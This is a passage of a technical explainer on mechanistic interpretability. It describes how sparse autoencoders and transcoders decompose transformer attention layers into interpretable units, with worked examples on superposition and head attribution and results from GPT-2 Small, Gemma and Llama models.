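# Sparse dictionary decompositions of transformer attention layers

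## Attention heads, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary decomposition of an attention layer rewrites the layer's computation as a sum of many small units, only a few of which are active at any one word. Attention layers are part of transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, turned to these decompositions because a transformer's built-in parts, its attention heads, are often hard to explain individually.

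A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back to it. Attention layers, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns each position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

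### What one attention layer computes

An attention layer consists of $H$ heads that run in parallel: 12 per layer in Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and 32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These are the original heads, as opposed to any units that a dictionary learns afterwards. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Each head $h$ first computes a query, a key and a value for every position:

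$$q_i^h = W_Q^h x_i, \qquad k_j^h = W_K^h x_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_V^h x_j$$

These vectors are short, with $d_h = 64$ entries in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. The dot product of a query with a key gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

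Head $h$ averages the values $v_j^h$, weighted by its attention pattern $A^h$, to give $z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h v_j^h$. The sum stops at position $i$ because a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

Introductory accounts such as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) set the $H$ vectors $z_i^h$ side by side and multiply the long vector by one output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut $W_O$ into one block per head, which turns the same operation into a plain sum:

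$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + W_O\,[z_i^1; \dots; z_i^H] \;=\; x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z_i^h$$

A head's four matrices act only in two pairs. Ignoring the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$, the attention score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}^h x_j$ with $W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h$, and the head's output is $\sum_j A_{ij}^h W_{OV}^h x_j$ with $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$. The first pair, called the QK circuit, determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the second, the OV circuit, determines what the head reads from an attended token and writes at the current one. To study them separately, one can run the model once, record all attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. The layer's output is then a linear function of its input (setting aside layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each layer), so it splits exactly into contributions from each head and each source token.

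The standard example of a head with a clear job is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in the text and the current token is a second "Harry". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Potter" to the token before it and records in the residual stream at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". The induction head's QK circuit matches the query from the current "Harry" against keys that carry this information, so the head attends to "Potter". Its OV circuit then copies the information it reads there and raises the logit of "Potter" as the next token. If the text holds no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and does nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random token sequences repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended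 to the right tokens.

### Superposition in neurons

If every head were as legible as this one, nobody would need a dictionary. The reasons to doubt it come from earlier work on neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reproduced the effect in a network small enough to inspect. It compresses a list of $n$ features (properties of the input) into a smaller number $m$ of dimensions and then tries to recover them:

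$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$ is the interference between features $i$ and $j$, the amount of one that wrongly appears in the readout of the other.

The smallest case stores two features in one number, with $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. When only the first feature is on, $h = 1$, the readout is $(1, -1)$, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer $(1, 0)$. When both are on, $h = 0$ and the network loses both. The scheme therefore helps only if the features seldom occur together, and the trained networks fit this pattern. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the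 trained network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It never helps a network without the ReLU, because such a network cannot discard the interference.

### Two ways a head fails as a unit

Transformers have fewer attention heads than neurons. A head's OV circuit can carry dozens of dimensions of information, but the head has only one attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues thought this unwieldy for small jobs, such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person. A natural elementary piece would be smaller than a head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this piece an attention unit, an operation that moves one kind of information between one kind of token pair. The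 idea that models consist of such units is a hypothesis.

One attention head may perform several functions, which makes it polysemantic. The one-layer models of 2021 already contained such heads, along with the errors they cause. One head raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current token, and its OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the promoted word. The head's effect is therefore a product $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where $a$ is "keep", $b$ is the current word and $c$ is the promoted word. Because neither factor depends on both $b$ and $c$, a head that raises the probability of both correct phrases must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Polysemantic heads also weaken the most common experiment on heads, which is deleting one to see what breaks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention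 Head Intervention* (2026) points out that the deletion then disrupts several functions at once, so it shows that the head matters but not what it does.

The opposite failure is that one operation can be spread over several heads. Only the sum of the heads' outputs enters the residual stream, so an operation's contribution need not come from a single head. In that case, someone who inspects one head will find part of the operation mixed with parts of others.

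*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) shows both failures together in small attention models that learn to fit a line from examples in the prompt. Each regression task requires a pair of heads with opposite signs, so two tasks require four heads. In a model with only three, one head served as the negative head for the first task and the positive head for the second, while the other two each contributed to both tasks, but unequally.

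### Toy models of attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more attention units than it has heads by spreading individual units over several heads. The first attempts to build an example of it failed. A research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), an informal series from its interpretability team, described one-layer transformers trained on patterns such as "0 … 1, then 4" and "0 … 2, then 5". When a head attends back to 0, its OV circuit has no information about whether the current token is 1 or 2, so one head cannot handle both patterns without errors. The trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads, and the team took this for superposition.

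Two months later, the team published a simpler explanation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) for July. Two heads are enough to implement a large number of such patterns. The first attends to the current token and always promotes its partner (4 for 1, 5 for 2). The second attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output. If the first head adds 3 to the logit of 4, the second subtracts 3 unless a 0 is present, so together they promote 4 only when there is a 0. The team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for this.

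Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, used a different task, in which each sequence ends in 0 and contains exactly two tokens from the range 1 to 4, and each unordered pair has its own correct answer. A two-head model solved this perfectly by having its heads prioritize tokens in opposite orders. The first head attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second reverses this order, starting with 1 and ending with 2. Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3 and promotes the answers for pairs that contain a 3, except the pair with 2, since it would have attended to a 2 instead. The second attends to the 4 and promotes the answers for pairs that contain a 4, except the pair with 1. Only the answer for 3 and 4 is promoted by both heads. The heads make sense only together, but this is not superposition in the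 strict sense, because the model split the task between heads without having run out of them. Greenspan and Wynroe found that a single head can solve the same task once $d_h$ is at least 4.

In Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly described a toy model that removes that doubt by fixing the true units in advance. There are five units, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, both random and mostly zeros. The target is the output these five would produce on a random residual stream, passed through a ReLU. A small model receives the five patterns and mixes them into two heads with a learned $2 \times 5$ matrix $M$, which also mixes the five OV matrices. Training minimizes the squared error against the target.

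The algebra leads straight back to neurons. Head $h$ has the pattern $\sum_k M_{hk} A^k$ and the OV matrix $\sum_l M_{hl} W^l$. Multiplying out and adding over both heads gives

$$\sum_{k,l} (M^\top M)_{kl}\; A^k x\, W^l,$$

where $A^k x\, W^l$ is shorthand for moving information along unit $k$'s pattern with unit $l$'s OV circuit. Terms with $k = l$ are correct and all others are interference. The matrix $M^\top M$ plays the part of $W^\top W$ in the neuron model, and when the team plotted the five columns of $M$ as points in a plane, the geometry strongly resembled the earlier results.

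A case with two units and two heads illustrates the cancellation. Let unit 1 have mixing weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ and unit 2 have $(0.71, -0.71)$. When unit 1's pattern is active, each head contributes half of the correct output, and the halves add up to 1. Each head also incorrectly applies unit 2's OV circuit, one with weight $0.5$ and the other with $-0.5$, and these contributions cancel exactly. Both heads look polysemantic, although the layer makes no error. This is not superposition, since there are as many heads as units.

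Five units cannot all cancel in two heads. The table uses the regular pentagon, the arrangement that five equal features take in the neuron model. Its numbers are calculated from that shape, not taken from trained weights. Only unit 2's pattern is active, and each unit's OV circuit, applied to the attended token, would write 1 to its own output coordinate.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
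|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight in head A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Mixing weight in head B | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| Output of head A | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Output of head B | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −0.90 |
| Sum (rounded) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| After ReLU | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

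Unit 2's own output has no error. In unit 3's coordinate, head A contributes −0.25, which reduces head B's unwanted 0.56 to 0.31. The ReLU sets the two large errors to zero because they are negative, leaving two errors of 0.31 and a squared error of about 0.19. Giving each head to a single unit would reproduce two units perfectly and the other three not at all, for an average squared error of 0.6 if the five are active equally often and one at a time.

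Jermyn, Olah and Conerly saw superposition only when the OV matrices were sparse. The table suggests this is because the ReLU can remove a wrong contribution only at a coordinate where no other output is expected, and dense OV matrices all write to the same coordinates. A larger limitation is that the model is given its attention patterns instead of computing them with a QK circuit and softmax. Its mixing weights can also make a pattern negative, which no original head can do. The model therefore shows that packing units into heads would be beneficial, but not that a transformer can learn the attention patterns this requires.

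A shared head is also weaker evidence of crowding than it looks. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a controlled study from 2026, trained transformers on sequences driven by several independent hidden factors, which the models represented in separate, orthogonal parts of the residual stream. In some runs, heads still served several factors, because the task determines only the heads' combined contribution. The evidence for sharing in real language models has grown, beginning with the comparisons by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues in *Progress on Attention*. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), no learned query or key component was confined to a single head.

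### Sparse autoencoders and their measures

If a layer's units lie across its heads, a method for finding them has to look at all the heads together and search for directions. Dictionary learning does this by factoring a matrix of recorded activations as $A = SD$ (here $A$ is no longer an attention pattern), where the rows of $D$ are directions and $S$, which says how strongly each direction is present at each token, consists mostly of zeros. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a factorization. For an activation vector $a$, such as the concatenated head outputs at one token, it computes

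$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one learned unit, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually fixed at length 1, is that unit's direction. There are normally many more units than entries in $a$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, penalizes total activation. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

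The penalty steers the dictionary towards directions that the heads share. For example, an activation of strength 2 along unit 2's direction in the pentagon is the vector $(0.62, 1.90)$. A dictionary with one direction per head reconstructs it with two active units, and the penalty applies to the sum of their activations, $0.62 + 1.90 = 2.52$. A dictionary that contains unit 2's direction needs only one active unit, and the penalty applies to an activation of 2.

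A low loss does not prove that the model itself uses the learned units. Anthropic's team found that, on synthetic data with a known number of factors, a measure of the total information in $S$ and $D$ identified the correct dictionary size. They also found interpretable features in small networks trained to read handwritten digits, but no comparable turning point, and low error required either a dictionary about as large as the dataset or many active units per example. A learned unit may therefore match an attention unit, a fragment of one, or only a cluster of similar inputs. An SAE also only re-describes activations at one place in the network, whereas a transcoder, a closely related method, predicts the output of a computation from its input.

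Researchers score these dictionaries with several measures. L0 is the average number of learned units active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. It equals $(L_{\text{del}} - L_{\text{rec}})/(L_{\text{del}} - L_{\text{orig}})$, where $L_{\text{del}}$, $L_{\text{rec}}$ and $L_{\text{orig}}$ are the model's prediction errors with the activations deleted, reconstructed and unchanged. Lowering L0 tends to raise reconstruction error, so comparing two dictionaries is of little use unless they match on one of these two measures. To test what a single head or learned unit does, researchers use path patching, which replaces or deletes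 its output and lets the change affect the model's answer only along chosen routes, for instance through the MLP layers but not through other attention heads.

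## Sparse autoencoders on concatenated head outputs

The simplest way to search all the heads of a layer together is to train one sparse autoencoder on their concatenated outputs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did this for three language models in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and called the result an attention output SAE.

### Training on z

Kissane and colleagues recorded the averaged values $z_i^h$ of every head in a layer and joined them end to end into one vector $z_i$. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 12 heads and each $z_i^h$ has 64 entries, so $z_i$ has 768 entries. In an autoencoder trained on these vectors, each learned unit $k$ has a direction $d_k$ of length 1, also with 768 entries.

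The training recipe for the two smaller models closely follows the one Anthropic's team used on MLP layers in 2023. The models read text in 128-token sequences, and a buffer shuffles the recorded vectors so that a training step does not draw mostly on neighbouring tokens. Training uses hundreds of millions to billions of vectors and periodically resets the weights of units that almost never activate. Each dictionary trained overnight on a single GPU.

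If each head had its own autoencoder, each autoencoder would capture only part of a unit that the layer spreads over several heads. Kissane and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on the concatenated head outputs $z_i$. They could also have trained it on the layer's output $W_O z_i$, and they expected to find the same features there because $W_O$ is a linear map. They chose $z_i$ because each of its entries still belongs to a known head. Multiplying by $W_O$ adds the heads' contributions together, so a direction in the sum no longer shows which head supplied which part. The two choices are not quite equivalent in training, because the loss on $z_i$ gives equal weight to errors of equal size, even where $W_O$ shrinks one error to almost nothing and amplifies the other.

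### Attributing a unit to heads and source tokens

Each unit's direction divides into one block per head, $d_k = [d_k^1; \dots; d_k^H]$. Weight-based head attribution is the share of the total block length that falls to one head:

$$s_k^h = \frac{\lVert d_k^h \rVert}{\sum_{g=1}^{H} \lVert d_k^g \rVert}$$

The score depends only on the dictionary's weights, so it is the same for every text. Sorting a layer's units by their share for one head shows what that head mostly writes. Kissane and colleagues used this method to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

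The score is only a proxy for how strongly a head writes a unit. It ignores $W_O^h$, which may stretch one head's block more than another's when mapping it to the residual stream. It also adds lengths rather than squared lengths, so small blocks count for a lot when there are many of them. For example, if one of 12 heads has a block of length 0.9 (81% of the squared length) and the other 11 share the rest equally, each of those 11 blocks has length 0.13, and the main head's share of the summed length is only 38%.

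A second measure uses the encoder and a particular text. Let $w_k$ be the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to unit $k$, cut into blocks in the same way. The input to the unit's ReLU is $w_k \cdot z_i$ plus a bias, and

$$w_k \cdot z_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_k^h \cdot z_i^h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \,(w_k^h \cdot v_j^h).$$

The first step splits a dot product of long vectors into one dot product per block. The second writes $z_i^h$ as a weighted average of values. Each term on the right is a single number, the contribution of head $h$ from source token $j$. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. Summing the terms over source tokens gives a score per head, and summing over heads gives a score per source token. With the attention pattern frozen, the terms plus the bias exactly equal the input to the ReLU.

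A small example has a layer with two heads, A and B, whose vectors have two entries each, and a text of three tokens, "black", "board", "black". The current token is the second "black". Head A behaves like an induction head and attends mostly to "board". The unit has encoder blocks $w^A = (1, 0)$ and $w^B = (0, 0.5)$ and a bias of $-0.8$.

| | First "black" | "board" | Current "black" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
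| Head A: attention weight | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Head A: value vector | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | |
| Head A: encoder block · value | 1 | 3 | −1 | |
| Head A: contribution | 0.1 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| Head B: attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Head B: value vector | (1, 0.8) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | |
| Head B: encoder block · value | 0.4 | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Head B: contribution | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
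| Both heads | 0.3 | 2.7 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

Averaging the values within each head before applying the encoder gives the same total. The averaged values are $z^A = (2.4, 1.1)$ and $z^B = (1.2, 0.8)$, and their dot products with the corresponding encoder blocks are 2.4 and 0.4, which sum to 2.8. Adding the bias gives an activation of 2.0. Head A supplies 86% of the 2.8, and the token "board" supplies 96% across both heads.

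Suppose the same unit has the direction $d = [(0.8, 0); (0, 0.6)]$, which has length 1. Weight-based attribution then gives head A a share of $0.8 / 1.4$, or 57%, and head B 43%. The two measures differ because the encoder blocks show which head's output switched the unit on, while the decoder blocks show which heads' outputs the unit helps to rebuild. Training does not force the two sets of weights to match.

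Attribution can also continue backwards. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at the source token if the layer normalization scale is also fixed. Each contribution can therefore be split again among the components that sum to that residual stream, such as the units of a dictionary trained there or the outputs of earlier layers. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that repeats this step through GPT-2 Small. On the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", it traced an attention unit in layer 3 from "She" back to the token "anda". There it found two residual stream units, one for names ending in "anda" and one for "Amanda" that promotes last names. The tool traces only between attention layers, because the activation function of an MLP layer is nonlinear.

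### Results in three models

The smallest of the three models, GELU-2L, has two layers. Its second attention layer has eight heads and a $z_i$ of 512 entries, so a dictionary of 16,384 units is 32 times as wide. For GPT-2 Small, the team trained one dictionary per layer, mostly with 24,576 units. They tested only one layer of the largest model, Google's Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters. The table lists selected results, with layers counted from zero.

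| Model and layer | Units | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 24,576 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 24,576 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 49,152 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 24,576 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 24,576 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

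Ten of the 12 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small recovered more than 80% of the loss. Eight had fewer than 20 active units per token on average, and none had more than 21. The Gemma-2B dictionary did worse than most of the others on every measure, but one layer isn't enough evidence to attribute this to the model's size. That dictionary also had no more units than the one for the two-layer model, and the team trained it with a different loss function.

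Loss recovered makes dictionaries look better for some parts of a network than for others, because it depends on how much damage the deletion does. Deleting the residual stream ruins a model, whereas deleting one attention layer leaves everything that other layers wrote to the residual stream. A residual stream dictionary can therefore recover a larger share of the loss than an attention dictionary while doing more harm to the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues advise recording the raw prediction errors as well. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used the raw increase in prediction error as their main measure. On Google's Gemma 2 models, the increase was consistently smaller for attention and MLP dictionaries than for residual stream dictionaries, although the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is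 because each layer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in one layer's output is a small error in the stream.

Two authors estimated the share of interpretable units by inspecting 30 random live units from each dictionary. For each unit, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, a sample of texts that activated it more weakly, the output tokens it promotes, and its attribution to heads and source tokens. They judged a unit interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and throughout the weaker ones. They excluded dead units, which made up about a quarter of the GELU-2L dictionary.

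Thirty units per layer give wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to nearly 100% for layer 4 of GPT-2 Small and from 41% to 77% for layer 8, so the drop between these layers is probably real. Most of the smaller differences between layers could be due to chance.

### Feature families

Many units resemble one another, and Kissane and colleagues sorted some of them into families. Three families appeared in all three models.

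Induction units predict that a particular token comes next because it followed the current token earlier in the text. One such unit in GELU-2L activates on any token that "board" has followed before, such as the second "black" in "blackboard … black". Expecting "board" is not enough to activate it. In a sentence about a student running fingernails on a chalk…, the model confidently predicted "board", but the unit activated only when the word "chalkboard" had appeared earlier in the sentence.

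The team also deleted the unit wherever it was active in 10 million tokens, and 82% of the resulting increase in loss occurred where "board" was the correct next token. Direct feature attribution assigned 94% of the unit's activation to head 1.6 (head 6 in layer 1), a known induction head. This percentage is the sum of that head's squared contributions divided by the sum for all heads. Most of the contribution came from "board" tokens, which accounted for over 99.9% of it when the activation was above 5.

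Weak activations fit the pattern less consistently. Some were loose repetitions that the simple test for the pattern missed. Others may occur because the autoencoder has too few units, since a feature without its own unit has to be represented by a mixture of existing units.

That shortage would follow from the size of the family. To count induction units, the team selected every dictionary unit with a weight-based attribution of at least 0.6 to head 1.6, which gave 586 candidates. A unit meets this demanding threshold only if head 1.6 holds at least 69% of the direction's squared length, or 94% if the other seven heads share the remainder equally.

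The team then tested each candidate on pairs of tokens ending in the token that the unit promotes most. The unit should stay off when a pair first occurs and activate on the pair's first token when the pair occurs again. Of the 586 candidates, 450 did so in more than 60% of cases, compared with 3 of 500 units that had little attribution to the head. Kissane and colleagues put the family at 5% of live units, which evidently counts all the candidates. The 450 that passed are about 3.6% of the roughly 12,500 live units. A similar search in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with a threshold of 0.5, produced 158 candidates, of which 117 passed.

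GELU-2L has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If it has an induction feature for each token, a dictionary of 16,384 units is too small to hold this family of features. A few more families with one feature per token would require very wide dictionaries.

Local context units activate for a short stretch with a clear end. One in GELU-2L is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and promotes the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of its activation, so it's a candidate for attention superposition. The heads all draw mainly on "Which" tokens, but in one text with two such tokens, head 1.7 attended mostly to the later one and head 1.3 about equally to both. The researchers left open whether the heads share one operation or perform several similar ones. They also had no explanation for why head 1.5 was important to this unit by direct feature attribution but not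 by decoder weights. The two measures can differ whenever the encoder and decoder blocks differ, as in the example with heads A and B.

High-level context units stay active for most of a text and track its subject. A unit for texts about pets promotes words such as "dog" and "canine". A single head can activate this unit by attending to earlier pet-related words. When the unit's activation is above 2, these words account for over 90% of the top head's contribution.

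GPT-2 Small has further families that did not turn up in the two-layer model:

- Duplicate token units in layer 3 activate when a token has occurred before. They draw on the earlier copy, whereas induction units draw on the token after it.
- Successor units in layer 9 continue a series, for instance promoting "17" after "16".
- Name mover units in the later layers promote a name from earlier in the text.
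- Suppression units in layer 10 lower the probability of a token that has already appeared.

The decoder weights of all four families point to heads that other researchers had already identified with these functions by other methods. This agreement is reassuring, but it arises partly because the researchers already knew these behaviours and could recognize them easily. They did not expect to find a unit in layer 9 that completes phrases like "two and a half". This unit has to combine the current words with a preceding number, which looks more like a computation for an MLP layer.

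### Open collections

Lieberum and colleagues later released attention output SAEs for much larger models, covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 units for the smaller model and 16,000 or 131,000 for the larger. Like those of Kissane and colleagues, these SAEs use the heads' concatenated outputs before $W_O$, which in Gemma 2 is also before an extra normalization at the end of the attention layer. They are JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each unit has its own learned threshold, below which its activation is set to zero, and the penalty applies to the number of active units.

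In a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, Lieberum and colleagues found a pattern that had not been shown in the smaller models. The attention dictionary's reconstruction error was close to zero at the first tokens of a text, rose quickly, and was almost flat after about 100 tokens. They suggest that attention does more when there are more earlier tokens to attend to. The 2024 work on GPT-2 Small trained its dictionaries on stretches of 128 tokens, which include few positions past the 100th.

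Llama Scope (2024) is a suite of 256 dictionaries covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Its attention dictionaries have about 32,000 or 128,000 units and decompose the attention layer's output after $W_O$. Direct feature attribution still works on this output because $w_k \cdot W_O z_i$ is again a sum over heads, but weight-based head attribution does not, since a unit's direction no longer has one block per head.

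For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's second collection, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained attention output SAEs on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, again using the concatenated head outputs before $W_O$. Each layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 units, at target L0 values of 10 and 100, and each dictionary has a version adapted to the chat-tuned model. Google's download page for one of the models, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, lists the attention dictionaries under "attn_out_all", which can mislead because it suggests the layer's final output.

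Llama Scope 2 covers a small model from Alibaba and takes a different approach from its predecessor, Llama Scope. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse sparse dictionaries, dates it to April 2026 on its *Qwen3-1.7B* page. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, its developers at Fudan University represent attention with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Unlike the units of an attention output SAE, Lorsa's units compute their own attention patterns.

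### The attention pattern as a given

An attention output SAE decomposes $z_i$ at the current token, after attention has already averaged over the source tokens. Its units therefore describe the result of attention but not why the heads attended where they did. Kissane and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not explain the QK circuits. Direct feature attribution recovers the source tokens for one text at a time, but it also takes the attention weights as given.

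In the worked example, the first "black" contributes 0.3 of the 2.8. If the other attention scores stayed the same, removing this token would raise the unit's activation from 2.0 to about 2.2, rather than lower it to 1.7. The softmax would distribute the token's attention weight over the remaining tokens, so head A would put 0.89 on "board" instead of 0.8.

In a real induction head the scores would change as well, and the activation would probably vanish, because the head uses its keys to attend to "board". Direct feature attribution follows only the values, so it can miss this dependence on the keys. For the "board" unit, it pointed almost only to "board" tokens. The researchers took a text that repeats "motherboard" and changed the first "mother" to "chalk", so that the later "mother" no longer had a match. By swapping activations between the two versions, they found that the unit depends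 on the output of head 0.2, a previous-token head.

The dictionary also doesn't specify what each unit reads. Two texts can produce the same $z_i$ from different source tokens through different heads, and the same units will then be active in both. To learn what a unit usually reads, a researcher has to collect attributions over many texts and look for a pattern. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to write the vector at each source token as a weighted sum of input features, so that a description of an attention feature can refer to the features it reads as well as the texts on which it activates.

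## Transcoders that carry features between tokens

A dictionary that encodes every source token at an attention layer's input can specify what each unit reads, because the layer has not yet moved information between tokens. Jermyn and colleagues built such a dictionary in 2025 by extending the transcoder, which other researchers had developed for MLP layers.

### Predicting a layer's output from its input

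A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on MLP layers of three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The encoder computes feature activations $f$ from the layer's input $x$, and the decoder computes a prediction $\hat y$ from $f$, with the same formulas as in an autoencoder. Training minimizes

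$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k .$$ The result is a wider and sparser stand-in for the original layer.

The main benefit of transcoders is that researchers can read connections between features directly from the weights. Each transcoder feature reads from and writes to the residual stream. If feature $k$ writes along $d_k$ and a feature $k'$ in a later layer reads along $w_{k'}$, the first contributes $f_k\,(d_k \cdot w_{k'})$ to the second at the same token. Only the activation $f_k$ depends on the text. With autoencoders on either side of an MLP layer, the connection between two features runs through the layer's neurons, and its strength varies with the input.

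Dunefsky and colleagues identified one feature in GPT-2 Small by comparing its encoder with the token embeddings, without looking at any text. The best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European and mainly Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 autoencoder features, a difference that could be due to chance.

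Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that these transcoders read and write at a single token position. Any influence across positions still has to pass through the original heads. To trace it, Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention patterns as given, so source token $j$ contributes $A_{ij}^h\,(w_{k'} \cdot W_{OV}^h x_j)$ to feature $k'$ at token $i$ through head $h$. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also freeze the patterns in *Circuit Tracing*, although their features can write to the MLP outputs of many layers. Both methods sparsify the MLP layers but leave the heads unchanged, even if those heads are polysemantic.

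In January 2024, Anthropic listed a version of the transcoder for attention, a wide attention block with a sparsity penalty that would predict an attention layer's output. Jermyn and colleagues later trained such blocks and found some interpretable heads, but could not resolve the training difficulties. Their multitoken transcoder is simpler because it reuses the original heads' attention patterns instead of learning its own.

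### Encoder, head loadings and decoder

A multitoken transcoder reads the residual stream at every token of a text. It predicts either the attention output at every token or the residual stream after the whole layer, MLP included. Feature $k$ has an encoder direction $w_k$, a decoder direction $d_k$ and a head loading vector $m_k$, which has one number for each original head and one more for an identity pattern. In the notation of the earlier sections, the three steps are

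$$f_k(j) = \text{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x_j + b_k),$$

$$g_k(i) = \sum_{j \le i} P_{ij}^k\, f_k(j), \qquad P_{ij}^k = m_k^0\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} m_k^h A_{ij}^h,$$

$$\hat y_i = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k g_k(i)\, d_k .$$

The encoder measures how strongly the feature is present at each source token $j$. The feature's own attention pattern $P^k$, a weighted sum of the original patterns, then moves these activations to the destination tokens, where the decoder writes the feature's direction. The term $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when source and destination are the same token and 0 otherwise. This identity pattern keeps a feature at its own token, which lets the transcoder imitate the residual connection or an MLP.

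The original patterns $A^h$ change with the text, but a feature's loadings stay fixed after training and may be negative. Consider an example with invented numbers, in which a layer with two heads processes the text "Harry", "Potter", "and", "Harry". A feature that encodes "the current token is Potter" has activation 2 at "Potter" and 0 elsewhere. Its loadings are 1.2 on head A (an induction head), −0.4 on head B, and 0 on the identity pattern.

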